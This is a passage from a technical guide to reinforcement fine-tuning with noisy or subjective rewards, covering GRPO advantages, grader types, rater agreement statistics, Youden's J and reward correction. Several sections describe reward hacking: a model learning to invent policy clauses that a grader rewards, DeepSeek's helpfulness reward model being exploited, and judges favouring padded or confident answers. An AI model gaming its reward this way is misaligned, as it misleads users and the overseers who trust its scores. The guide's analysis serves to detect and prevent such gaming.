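# Reinforcement fine-tuning with noisy or subjective rewards: when to use it and what to do instead

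## How reinforcement fine-tuning learns from a reward

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains a language model further after its general training. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* summarizes the cycle as "sample, grade, update".

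A team using reinforcement fine-tuning has to supply the grader, which is the model's only source of information about what makes an answer good. This matters most when the reward depends on human judgement, because people make mistakes and often disagree.

### Where the method comes from

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players towards goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as doing a backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Because nobody can watch thousands of hours of play, they trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's choices, and used it to score the agent. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*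 (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3. Their team of 40 contractors first wrote example answers, then ranked the model's outputs. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gave the language model's outputs. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

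Later work dropped the human preferences wherever a machine could check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a fixed check, such as matching the final answer to a maths problem, and called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In December 2024, OpenAI announced a research program called "reinforcement fine-tuning" and recommended the method for tasks that are easy to grade against what it called a "correct" answer. In 2025 the company opened it to verified organisations on its o4-mini model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*. OpenAI has since begun to wind down its fine-tuning platform, which no longer takes new users. Other laboratories have published their algorithms, so the technique doesn't depend on that product.

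### One training step

The best-known of those algorithms is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics. (They also use the abbreviation RFT, but for rejection sampling fine-tuning, a different method.)

At the start of a step, the current model answers a question from the training set many times. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. Shao and colleagues drew 64 answers per question, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, used 16. The grader then scores every answer. In the simplest scheme, which *ReSyn* (2026) describes, a correct answer gets 1 and any other gets 0.

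The algorithm doesn't use these rewards as they stand. It asks how each answer did against the others in its group, and this relative score is the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the grader gives three of them a score of 1 and the other five a score of 0. The group mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each answer that scored 1 has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each answer that scored 0 has an advantage of (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. Before rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero.

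This calculation divides the squared deviations by eight, the convention that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out. Dividing by seven gives +1.21 and −0.72 instead. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with the group's size and the diversity of its rewards, among the things that affect how informative the estimate is. Diversity matters far more than the convention, as other splits of the same eight answers show:

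| Answers with reward 1 | Advantage of each 1 | Advantage of each 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the group about which answers to prefer. When only one answer's reward differs, its advantage is large, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, attributes to the division by the standard deviation. This is a problem when the grader is unreliable. If all eight answers are bad and the grader accepts one by mistake, training reinforces that answer as strongly as it can reinforce any answer in a group of eight.

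Finally, the algorithm changes the weights. Tokens (words or pieces of words) in answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage become less likely. Two mechanisms limit these changes. Once a token's probability has moved a set amount from its value when the model wrote the answer, clipping removes any further gain from moving it in the same direction. There is also a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. In the basic version, every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so a false sentence in an accepted answer is reinforced as much as the true ones around it.

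Reinforcement fine-tuning can require millions of grades. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a first model, R1-Zero, that trained on 32 questions per step with 16 answers each for 10,400 steps, or roughly 5.3 million graded answers. No panel of experts could grade that many, so human judgement nearly always reaches the model through an automatic substitute. With fixed checks as the grader, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

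### How it differs from supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Shao and colleagues describe SFT and GRPO with one formula, in which training changes the probability of each text according to a weight. In SFT the texts are a fixed set and the weight is always 1, while in GRPO the texts are the model's own latest samples and the weight depends on the reward.

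In SFT, a wrong label is one bad example among many good ones. If the same error appears in 5% of the examples, the model should learn to make it about 5% of the time. In RFT, an error that earns a high reward can become much more common than that, because training reinforces whichever outputs score best.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. For example, a grader might accept any answer that cites a clause of the company's policy, whether or not the clause exists. Early in training, perhaps one answer in eight invents a clause. If the other seven cite nothing and score 0, the answer with the invented clause gets an advantage of +2.65. The next group then tends to contain more invented clauses, which continue to outscore answers that cite nothing. Once all eight answers invent a clause, every advantage is zero, and only the drift penalty pulls the model back.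 The model doesn't need to intend to cheat, because random sampling produces the variants and training reinforces the ones that score.

DeepSeek ran into this problem with a reward model for helpfulness, which its team trained on 66,000 pairs of answers to general questions. Another language model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. The team dropped pairs without a clear winner and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. During training, the reward still rose while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The evidence is a single chart, and *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't identify which bias the model had exploited. In response, the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. They used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

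Christiano and colleagues instead kept collecting human comparisons of the agent's current behaviour throughout training, so that the reward model could be trained on new exploits as they appeared. They found that this kept the agent from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. It is a good remedy for teams that can keep raters available during training.

When Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO, they noted that existing methods rely fully on the reward, although even PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions labelled by well-trained annotators, contains about 20% wrong labels. That figure is rough, since it comes from a comment on the dataset's GitHub page. They also found that after training, the answer their model gave most often across many samples was more likely to be right, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not improve. In that 7-billion-parameter model, at least,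 RFT seems to have made good answers more frequent without adding new ability. If so, the grader mostly selects among things the model can already do, including its bad habits.

### Four kinds of grader

A program is the cheapest grader to run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives unit tests for code and proof checkers for logic as examples. People have to write the tests, and the quality of the reward depends on how thorough the tests are. An automatic checker can pass a wrong answer, as when code exploits a gap in the tests, and it can also reject a correct one. The guide says only the first error is possible, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both.

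Comparing a model's answer with a reference answer requires someone, usually an expert, to write or confirm the right answer to every training question. Software then checks for an exact match or measures how similar the two answers are. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to the company's grading tools, suggests exact matching for answers such as a city's name and similarity scores for answers of about a paragraph. Similarity is a weak measure of correctness, though, because an answer can share most of its words with the reference paragraph and reverse its conclusion.

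A reward model needs comparisons, and a lot of them. The set that Ouyang and colleagues used for theirs covered 33,000 prompts. The usual way to fit one is to give each answer a score such that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

and to adjust the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible. A gap of one point then means a 73% chance that the rater picks A. Chess ratings work in a similar way. The finished reward model carries the tastes of whoever did the comparing, and Ouyang and colleagues are open about this: their method aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their contractors and their own researchers.

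A language model acting as judge needs less data, but people have to write a prompt explaining what deserves which score, sometimes as a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. They also have to grade a sample of answers themselves to check whether the judge ranks answers as an expert would. OpenAI recommends the same comparison for catching reward hacking, where the judge gives high scores to answers that experts score poorly.

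Teams can combine different types of scoring in one reward. In OpenAI's worked example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy with a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. An exact-match check scores the verdict, a judge scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average of the two. A correct verdict therefore receives a reward of 0.5 even if the explanation scores 0.

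### Four faults that pass for noise

People use "noisy reward" for at least four different faults, and a repair for one may do nothing for another.

The simplest errors are random, such as a rater pressing the wrong key, and they have no pattern for the model to learn. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, so the rater makes the wrong choice 5% of the time even when one clip is obviously better. Cai and colleagues describe an unreliable checker with two numbers, the false positive rate (the share of bad answers it accepts) and the false negative rate (the share of good answers it rejects). If the false negative rate is 10%, every good answer has the same 10% chance of being rejected, whatever the question and however the model phrased it.

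Systematic error has a pattern. OpenAI gives the example of an exact-match check that marks an answer down for writing "1" where the stored value is "1.0", or for abbreviating the name of a state. The check makes the same mistake every time it runs. Training against this check would probably just teach the model to write "1.0", which is harmless. It is worse to train against a judge that consistently overrates long or confident answers, or against a wrong reference answer, which misgrades every sample for its question.

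Raters can disagree even when nobody makes a mistake. The online edition of The RLHF Book, a textbook on human feedback, gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply briskly tells them to practise and stop overthinking, while another starts by sympathising. Two competent raters could pick different replies and stand by their choices after reconsidering. Averaging their grades produces a number that neither of them would give. Disagreement can also come from carelessness or unclear instructions, so a team can't tell what has gone wrong from a low agreement rate alone.

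The last fault is a criterion too vague to apply. When raters judge whether a reply is "professional", one will look at its tone while another looks for spelling mistakes, and the same rater may read the word differently on different days. The judge's prompt in OpenAI's security example avoids this by describing five score levels and giving sample answers for them. For example, "Yes, Copernicus follows GDPR standards" gets 0.75 because it is mostly correct but leaves out the compliance reports. A language model judge given a vague criterion may well apply one reading of it to every answer, so its grades will look consistent. But if that reading isn't the one the team had in mind, the grades will have a systematic error that training can exploit.

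## Checking whether a task is suitable

A team can learn most of what it needs to know about a task before training anything. The developer guide from OpenAI gives five conditions for using reinforcement fine-tuning, and OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* explains some of them further:

- Qualified experts who work independently reach the same answer.
- An automatic grader can score the answers.
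- The untrained model's scores vary, instead of all sitting at the minimum or the maximum.
- The model already succeeds at the task some of the time.
- A lucky guess doesn't earn a high reward.

OpenAI considers the best candidates to be tasks on which experts consistently agree and current models still struggle. Subject matter alone doesn't determine whether a task is suitable, since OpenAI's list of uses includes medical coding, tax analysis and enforcing content moderation policies, all of which call for judgement.

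Take a moderation team that wants a model to label posts as harassment or not. Before training, two reviewers label the same 1,000 posts:

| | Reviewer B: harassment | Reviewer B: not harassment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: harassment | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Reviewer A: not harassment | 100 | 650 | 750 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

### Measuring agreement

The reviewers agree on 800 posts, or 80%, but most posts are harmless, and two people who label most posts harmless will often agree by chance. If each reviewer labeled posts at random, calling a quarter of them harassment, both would say "yes" on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of posts and "no" on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%, so they would agree 62.5% of the time.

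Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, the two reviewers' kappa is (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

How good 80% agreement is depends on how often the reviewers use each label. If each had called half the posts harassment, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. If each had called only a tenth of them harassment, chance agreement would be 82%, so 80% would be slightly worse than chance. Raw percentages therefore don't compare well across tasks. Kappa has no universal pass mark either, so it helps to check agreement on each label separately. When one reviewer says "not harassment", the other agrees 87% of the time (650 of 750), but when one says "harassment",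 the label the team cares about, the other agrees only 60% of the time (150 of 250).

A smaller pilot gives a less precise estimate. The margin of error on the 80% is about 2.5 percentage points either way with 1,000 posts and about 8 with 100.

Under OpenAI's condition, the experts should see only the instructions and information that the model will see. Suppose the experts can read the whole conversation but the model gets a single post. "See you tomorrow" might be a threat in one conversation and a friendly goodbye in another. The experts would agree with each other, but the model would be rewarded for a label in one case and penalized for giving identical text the same label in the other. The best it could do is pick the more common label. The experts should also work separately, because people who confer can settle on an answer that none of them would have given alone.

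When agreement among experts is low, OpenAI advises rewriting the prompt, adding context or splitting the task into clearer parts until they agree. This should help when the instructions are unclear, but much less when the experts hold different values.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Disagreement also limits how well any model can score. On each of the 200 disputed posts, the model's label matches one reviewer and contradicts the other. Even if it matches both reviewers on the other 800, its average match with the two of them is (800 + 100) / 1,000 = 90%. For any task with two possible answers,

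highest possible average match = (1 + agreement) / 2

A model can match one reviewer more often than this, but only by matching the other less. If the training labels all come from reviewer A and the model matches more than 90% of them, it has probably picked up some of A's habits. That is fine if A is the better reviewer, but the team should check whether that is true.

The baseline score matters as much as the maximum. A model that answers "not harassment" to everything matches each reviewer on 750 posts, or 75%. The best possible model would score only 15 percentage points higher, so the team would have to detect any improvement within that range.

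Open-ended work can have a lower ceiling. The contractors who ranked outputs for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When two of them disagreed, a reward model could match only one, so its average agreement with a typical pair could not exceed about 86%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They judged replies to general requests. Specialists in medicine or law may agree more or less often, so a team in those fields has to measure how often its own experts agree.

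### Agreement and correctness

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. If neither recognises a new coded slur, they will label every post that contains it as harmless, and their agreement rate will be high. Training on those labels would teach the model to let the slur through.

This objection is fair, but measuring agreement is still useful. If every post has a right answer, each disputed post has exactly one wrong label. At least 200 of the reviewers' 2,000 labels are therefore wrong, an error rate of at least 10%. The true rate could be higher, because both reviewers could be wrong about any of the 800 posts they agreed on. Low agreement is a good reason to reject or rework a task, but high agreement isn't enough to show that the task is suitable.

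To look for shared mistakes, the team needs evidence from outside the pair. It could check the labels against the outcomes of user appeals, or give a senior reviewer a random sample of the agreed posts and more time to study each one. Teams often skip this step. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example that uses medical questions, says it is critical to verify the stored answers, but then says it will trust the dataset.

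### Lucky guesses and lopsided labels

The grader usually checks only the final answer, so it rewards a lucky guess as highly as a correct answer reached by reasoning. Suppose a model works out the right label on 20% of its attempts and guesses on the other 80%. With two equally common labels, half the guesses are right, so 60% of all attempts are rewarded, and two-thirds of those are guesses. With ten equally common labels, 28% of attempts are rewarded, and only 29% of those are guesses.

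Training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a rewarded answer. In the two-label version, most of that reasoning had nothing to do with the result. Training can still favour real reasoning because its average reward is 1, against 0.5 for a guess, but the signal is weaker and noisier than with ten labels, where the average reward for a guess is only 0.1.

Lopsided labels are worse, because the model can learn to guess the more common label. Three-quarters of the posts in the example are labeled "not harassment". Whenever the model's answers to one of these posts differ, training makes "not harassment" more likely. The other posts have the opposite effect, but there are fewer of them, so the easiest thing for the model to learn is to say "not harassment" more often, whatever the post contains. The harassment task therefore fails this test as it stands.

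Dropping the disputed posts leaves 800 posts with perfect agreement, but always answering "not harassment" would then be right on 650 of them, or 81%. OpenAI recommends balancing the labels or giving rare cases more weight. The team could keep all 150 posts that both reviewers called harassment and draw 150 of the other 650, which lowers the score for a constant answer to 50%. Those 300 examples are enough for a trial, since OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred. The team should still test the trained model on the natural mix of posts, because a model trained on equal numbers may flag too many harmless ones.

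A coin toss would still earn half the reward. OpenAI suggests dividing the labels into subclasses or asking for an open-ended answer. The team might ask which rule a post breaks and which sentence breaks it. That makes guessing much harder, but the reviewers now have to agree on the rule and the sentence as well. They will probably agree less often, so the team has to measure agreement again.

### Scoring the untrained model

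The two conditions about the model's scores follow from how GRPO calculates advantages, which are all zero when every answer in a group gets the same reward. OpenAI describes its own algorithm only as applying "policy-gradient updates", but it likewise explains that there is no signal to learn from if the grader can't separate good answers from bad ones.

With a pass-or-fail grader, a group of n answers to a question is useful when it contains both passes and fails. If each answer passes independently with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

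| Chance that one answer passes | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 57% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 57% | over 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

If a model passes 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight answers contain no passing answer and are wasted. Larger groups, like the 64 answers that Shao and colleagues drew, make many of these questions usable but require more sampling and grading. As OpenAI says, a model with a true success rate of zero can't improve this way, but a small test can't show that the rate is zero. A model that fails 100 attempts in a row could still have a success rate of about 3%.

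The average score can also make an unsuitable task look suitable. OpenAI's guide treats an average between the minimum and the maximum as a sign that the task provides enough signal for training. But a model could score 50% overall by always passing half the questions and always failing the rest, in which case no group of answers to the same question would be useful for training. The team should sample several answers to each question and count the questions on which the rewards differ.

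Partial credit can help when passes are rare. OpenAI recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve, and Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)* also suggests partial credit. If all eight answers are wrong but two are nearly right, a graded score can score those two higher, while a pass-or-fail check gives all eight a zero. This works well only if the score measures how close an answer is to being right.

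OpenAI's medical example shows how difficult that can be. The writers took 100 training questions from a set of 9,169 and asked o4-mini for a single phrase in reply to each. Their grader gave 85% of the weight to the similarity between the wording of the reply and that of the stored answer, and 15% to an exact match. Over three runs, the untrained model averaged 0.57, 0.59 and 0.57. Those averages fall comfortably between the minimum and the maximum, but the individual scores are stranger:

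| Model's answer | Stored answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| gallstone ileus | gall stone ileus | 0.82 |
| hypopituitarism | pituitary adenoma | 0.48 |
| acute rheumatic fever | postinfectious glomerulonephritis | 0.22 |
| amygdala | hippocampus | 0.18 |

The model lost 0.18 on the first question because of a space. On the second, it named a hormone deficiency when the stored answer was a tumour, but earned nearly half the credit because the two names share most of a word. Naming the wrong part of the brain earned 0.18. An average score of 0.57 therefore doesn't mean that 57% of the answers were right. In the first run, 84 of the 100 answers scored below 1, but some of those, like the gallstone answer, were correct. A team that reads about 50 scored answers before training will quickly find problems like these.

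Repeated runs also matter because a model's score varies from one run to the next. OpenAI's larger o3 model averaged between 0.59 and 0.62 on the same questions. The two models' overall averages differ by about 0.02, roughly the same as the spread between runs of a single model. A team that scores its model only once before and once after training could mistake a difference of that size for progress.

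Microsoft also recommends testing the unmodified model on the validation data with the grader intended for training, and choosing another grader if the scores aren't what you expected. It advises balancing the classes and starting with a few hundred examples, then increasing to about 1,000 if necessary. This isn't independent support for OpenAI's conditions, since Microsoft was offering the same o4-mini model and parts of its advice closely follow OpenAI's wording. Microsoft automatically paused any job once it had cost $5,000, which gives an idea of how much money testing the unmodified model first can save.

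### Testing a model judge

The remaining condition is that software can grade the answers without a person. It can grade the harassment label by exact match. If the team also wants a short explanation with each label, it will probably need a language model as the judge. It then has to test the judge as it would test a new reviewer. OpenAI and Microsoft both recommend running several candidate answers, along with known correct ones, through the judge to see whether its grades are stable and match people's preferences. They also suggest including examples of great, fair and poor answers in the judge's prompt.

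The team can have the judge grade each answer several times and see how much the scores change. Small changes matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the judge gives one of them 0.75 and the others 0.70. The answer with 0.75 gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. A judge with a fine scale can therefore give varied scores, making the task seem to meet OpenAI's condition, even when the answers are equally good.

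The test compares how much the judge's grades vary for the same answer with how much they vary across different answers to the same question. If repeated grades of one answer have a standard deviation of 0.10, and single grades of different answers have a standard deviation of 0.12, the judge's inconsistency accounts for 0.10² / 0.12², or about 70%, of the variance between answers, because variances add. Averaging four grades for each answer would cut that share to about 36%, but would require four times as much grading.

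Some tools let the user fix the random seed, and one of Microsoft's sample configurations does so. The judge may then give the same text the same grade each time without being any more reliable. A better test with a fixed seed is whether the grade stays the same after a trivial edit, such as swapping in a synonym or adding a line break.

If the judge compares two answers, the team should **show it each pair in both orders**. If the judge changes its choice on, say, 40 of 200 pairs, it is responding to position rather than quality on those 40, and the team can count them as ties or leave them out. For a judge that grades one answer at a time, the nearest equivalent is to rearrange the criteria or examples in its prompt.

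A judge's agreement with experts should be measured against the experts' agreement with each other. If two experts accept or reject the same explanations 80% of the time, a judge that agrees with each of them about 80% of the time is doing roughly as well as a third expert. A judge that agrees with one expert 95% of the time and with the other 75% matches the first expert whenever the two disagree. A team that requires 95% agreement with both has set an impossible target, because the judge's average agreement with the two experts can't exceed 90%.

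The comparison between the judge and experts should use several answers to each question, written by the model that the team plans to train. A judge can agree with experts overall just by giving high scores on easy questions and low scores on hard ones, where the model usually fails, even if it ranks the answers to each question at random. Such a judge is no help in training. GRPO subtracts the average score for each question, so only the ranking of answers to the same question matters.

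The sample should also include answers that the team has deliberately made worse, for example by padding a mediocre explanation to twice its length, rewriting it in a more confident tone, or citing a rule that doesn't exist. If any of these changes raises the score, the model is likely to learn the same trick in training. The team should also check what happens when the judge fails. In Microsoft's service, a reply from the judge that wasn't a number counted as a score of 0, so an answer could be rejected because the judge made a formatting mistake.

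A judge that passes these tests before training may still misgrade the answers the model writes later. OpenAI's service kept the three versions of the model with the highest average reward on the validation set, so even the final candidates were selected using the judge's scores. Experts should therefore grade a fresh sample of answers from those versions before anyone deploys one.

### Where the commercial services stand

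OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start training jobs from 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI extended the restriction to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, a date that a customer also quotes from OpenAI's email in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

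OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service had probably ended by early December 2026. OpenAI's guide lists o4-mini as the only model that supports it, and in April 2026 the company scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October. *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a TecAdmin how-to article from about the start of December, says that o4-mini did shut down that day. OpenAI had also dropped the model from its list of upcoming shutdowns by November, which is consistent with a shutdown but doesn't confirm it. The article says that new fine-tuning jobs of any kind will end on 15 December 2026, but OpenAI's November list gave 6 January 2027. A customer with a job to run should check with OpenAI and plan for the earlier date.

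Two OpenAI shutdowns affect the tests described above. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, which its guide recommends for scoring the untrained model, to shut down on 30 November 2026, and it directs users to a tool called Promptfoo. The GPT-4o version that acts as judge in OpenAI's security-policy example is due to shut down on 14 January 2027. Replacing the judge changes the reward, so a team that does this needs to repeat the tests with the new judge.

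As of mid-2025, Microsoft's service was a preview and also supported only o4-mini. In February 2026 Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers, according to a post on its blog, davevoutila's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026). Microsoft's guide listed neither model for reinforcement fine-tuning. A team starting now may well have to run one of the published algorithms on a model whose weights it can download. It would then have to build its own screening, monitoring and spending limits, but it could keep the model and the judge unchanged for as long as it needs them.

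## What random grading errors do to training

A grader that makes random mistakes usually slows training without sending it in the wrong direction. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out when this holds for GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards of 1 and 0.

### One number for a grader

Their result depends on how often the grader accepts good answers (the true positive rate) and how often it accepts bad ones (the false positive rate):

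J = true positive rate − false positive rate

Statisticians call this Youden's index. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that tosses a coin has a J of 0, and so does one that accepts everything, because neither separates good answers from bad. A grader with a J below 0 is more likely to accept a bad answer than a good one.

J is different from accuracy. If 95% of a model's answers are bad, a grader that rejects everything is right 95% of the time, but its J is 0. To measure J, experts have to sort a sample of answers into good and bad, and the team counts how many of each the grader accepts. If it accepts 90 of 100 good answers and 30 of 100 bad ones, J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, with a margin of error of about ±0.11.

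### How J affects learning

On average, a good answer earns a reward equal to the true positive rate, and a bad answer earns the false positive rate. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both and divides both by the same standard deviation, so their average advantages differ by

advantage gap = J / standard deviation of the reward

The standard deviation depends on the share of all answers, good or bad, that the grader accepts. If p is the share of bad answers, the accepted share is q = (1 − p) × true positive rate + p × false positive rate, and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)).

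If half the answers are bad, the grader with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 accepts 60% of all answers. The standard deviation is then about 0.49, and the gap is 0.6 / 0.49, or about 1.22. A perfect grader would accept exactly half the answers, for a standard deviation of 0.5 and a gap of 2.0. The unreliable grader therefore pushes the model in the right direction, but only 61% as hard as a perfect grader would.

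Rad and colleagues then derived how the share of bad answers changes during training:

rate of change of p = −(learning rate) × (J / standard deviation) × p² × (1 − p)²

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once because a group needs both good and bad answers to be useful, and once because probabilities near 0 or 1 change less when the model's weights change.

Every other quantity in the equation is positive, so the direction of training depends only on the sign of J:

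- If J is above 0, bad answers become rarer and the model learns.
- If J is 0, there is no average push either way, and the model drifts with the luck of sampling.
- If J is below 0, bad answers spread until the model produces nothing else.

Rad and colleagues summarise the case where J is above 0 as "rate, not fate". Random errors change how long training takes, but the share of bad answers still heads to zero. As a rule of thumb, they say that a grader with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. (Their printed formula for this ratio is upside down, and would make training with a worse grader faster.)

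The rule works best when good and bad answers are about equally common. For the grader with rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the speed of learning compared with a perfect grader is:

| Share of bad answers | Very large groups | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 45% |
| 90% | 38% | 49% |
| 50% | 61% | 61% |
| 10% | 49% | 56% |
| 1% | 19% | 53% |

The equation applies to very large groups, where a perfect grader gives a rare good or bad answer a very large advantage. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.65 in size, so a perfect grader outperforms a noisy one by less. The last column repeats the calculation for groups of eight, averaging over the grades the grader could give the other seven answers. A team using small groups can expect training with this grader to take roughly twice as long.

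### A test with artificial errors

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They used unit tests to decide whether each program was correct, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They used groups of eight, trained for 1,410 steps without the penalty for drifting from the reference copy of the model, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems on its first attempt.

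| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matched the theory in every row. Even a grader that rejected 70% of correct programs improved the model, as long as it accepted no wrong ones.

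The collapse at a J of −0.1 was worse than the equation predicts, since that value should push the model down much more slowly than a J of 0.3 pushes it up. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may have written longer answers that ran past the length limit. The training software scored those answers 0, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further. A team should therefore keep J above zero by some margin, especially since it can't tell a J of 0.1 from a J of 0 with a small sample.

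The experiment doesn't establish "rate, not fate", the idea that grading errors slow training without changing how good the model eventually gets. When training stopped, the models with better graders were still ahead, and the curves for all the graders with a J above 0 were still rising. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where the curves would end. Even if the models would eventually perform equally well, slower training would leave a team with a fixed budget with a worse model.

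The two graders with a J of 0.3 also gave different results, and false positives did more damage than false negatives. The rarity of good answers explains this better than the formula for late training that Rad and colleagues connect it to, because that formula favours the grader with no false negatives, which did worse. At the start of this experiment, 87% of answers were bad. At that rate, a grader that accepts every good answer and 70% of the bad ones gives about 82% of its rewards to bad answers, while a grader that rejects 70% of the good answers and all the bad ones rewards only good answers. In groups of eight, the advantage gap is about 0.60 for the lenient grader and 0.75 for the strict one. When a model still fails most of the time, a team that has to choose between these errors should generally prefer the stricter grader.

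### Where the theory stops applying

Most training recipes keep the drift penalty, which changes the prediction. Rad and colleagues show that with the penalty on, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so some bad answers remain. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) proves that random errors make the final accuracy strictly lower in this case, so they affect where training ends as well as how long it takes. The loss of accuracy shrinks as the penalty gets weaker.

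The theory also applies to each question separately. Suppose a grader has a J of 0.8 on 90% of the questions and −0.5 on the other 10%. Its average J is 0.67, well above zero, but training still makes the model worse on the 10% where J is negative.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the grader treats all bad answers to a question alike. For example, the grader that rewards invented policy clauses might accept 90% of good answers, every answer that invents a clause, and no other bad answers. If 30% of bad answers invent a clause, its false positive rate is 0.3 and its J is 0.6, as in the worked example. But an answer that invents a clause always earns 1, while a good answer earns 0.9 on average. Good answers may become more common at first, but training will eventually favour answers that invent clauses. As these replace the other bad answers, the false positive rate rises towards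 1 and J falls towards −0.1.

In that example, extra training makes the outcome worse, so following the advice for random errors would do harm. The equation allows J to change during training, and its sign still gives the direction of learning at each moment. But Rad and colleagues kept the error rates fixed in their experiments. A team can't count on fixed error rates, so it should measure J again on fresh answers during training.

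The theory also covers only rewards of 0 and 1. A judge that gives scores such as 0.70 and 0.75 has no single true positive rate or false positive rate. A team could choose a cut-off and convert the scores to 0 or 1, but it would lose the partial credit that helps when full successes are rare.

### Two ways to correct the reward

If a team knows how often its grader errs, it can try to undo the errors. Cai and colleagues proposed two ways to do this for a grader with a J above 0. Their backward correction replaces each reward with an estimate of what a perfect grader would have given:

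corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

The denominator is J, which is 0.6 for the grader in the worked example because its false positive rate is 0.3 and its false negative rate is 0.1. An accepted answer gets a reward of (1 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 1.17, and a rejected answer gets (0 − 0.3) / 0.6 = −0.50. The grader accepts a good answer 90% of the time, so a good answer's average reward is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.50 = 1. It accepts a bad answer 30% of the time, so a bad answer's average reward is 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.50 = 0. Individual answers can still get the wrong reward, but the errors cancel on average.

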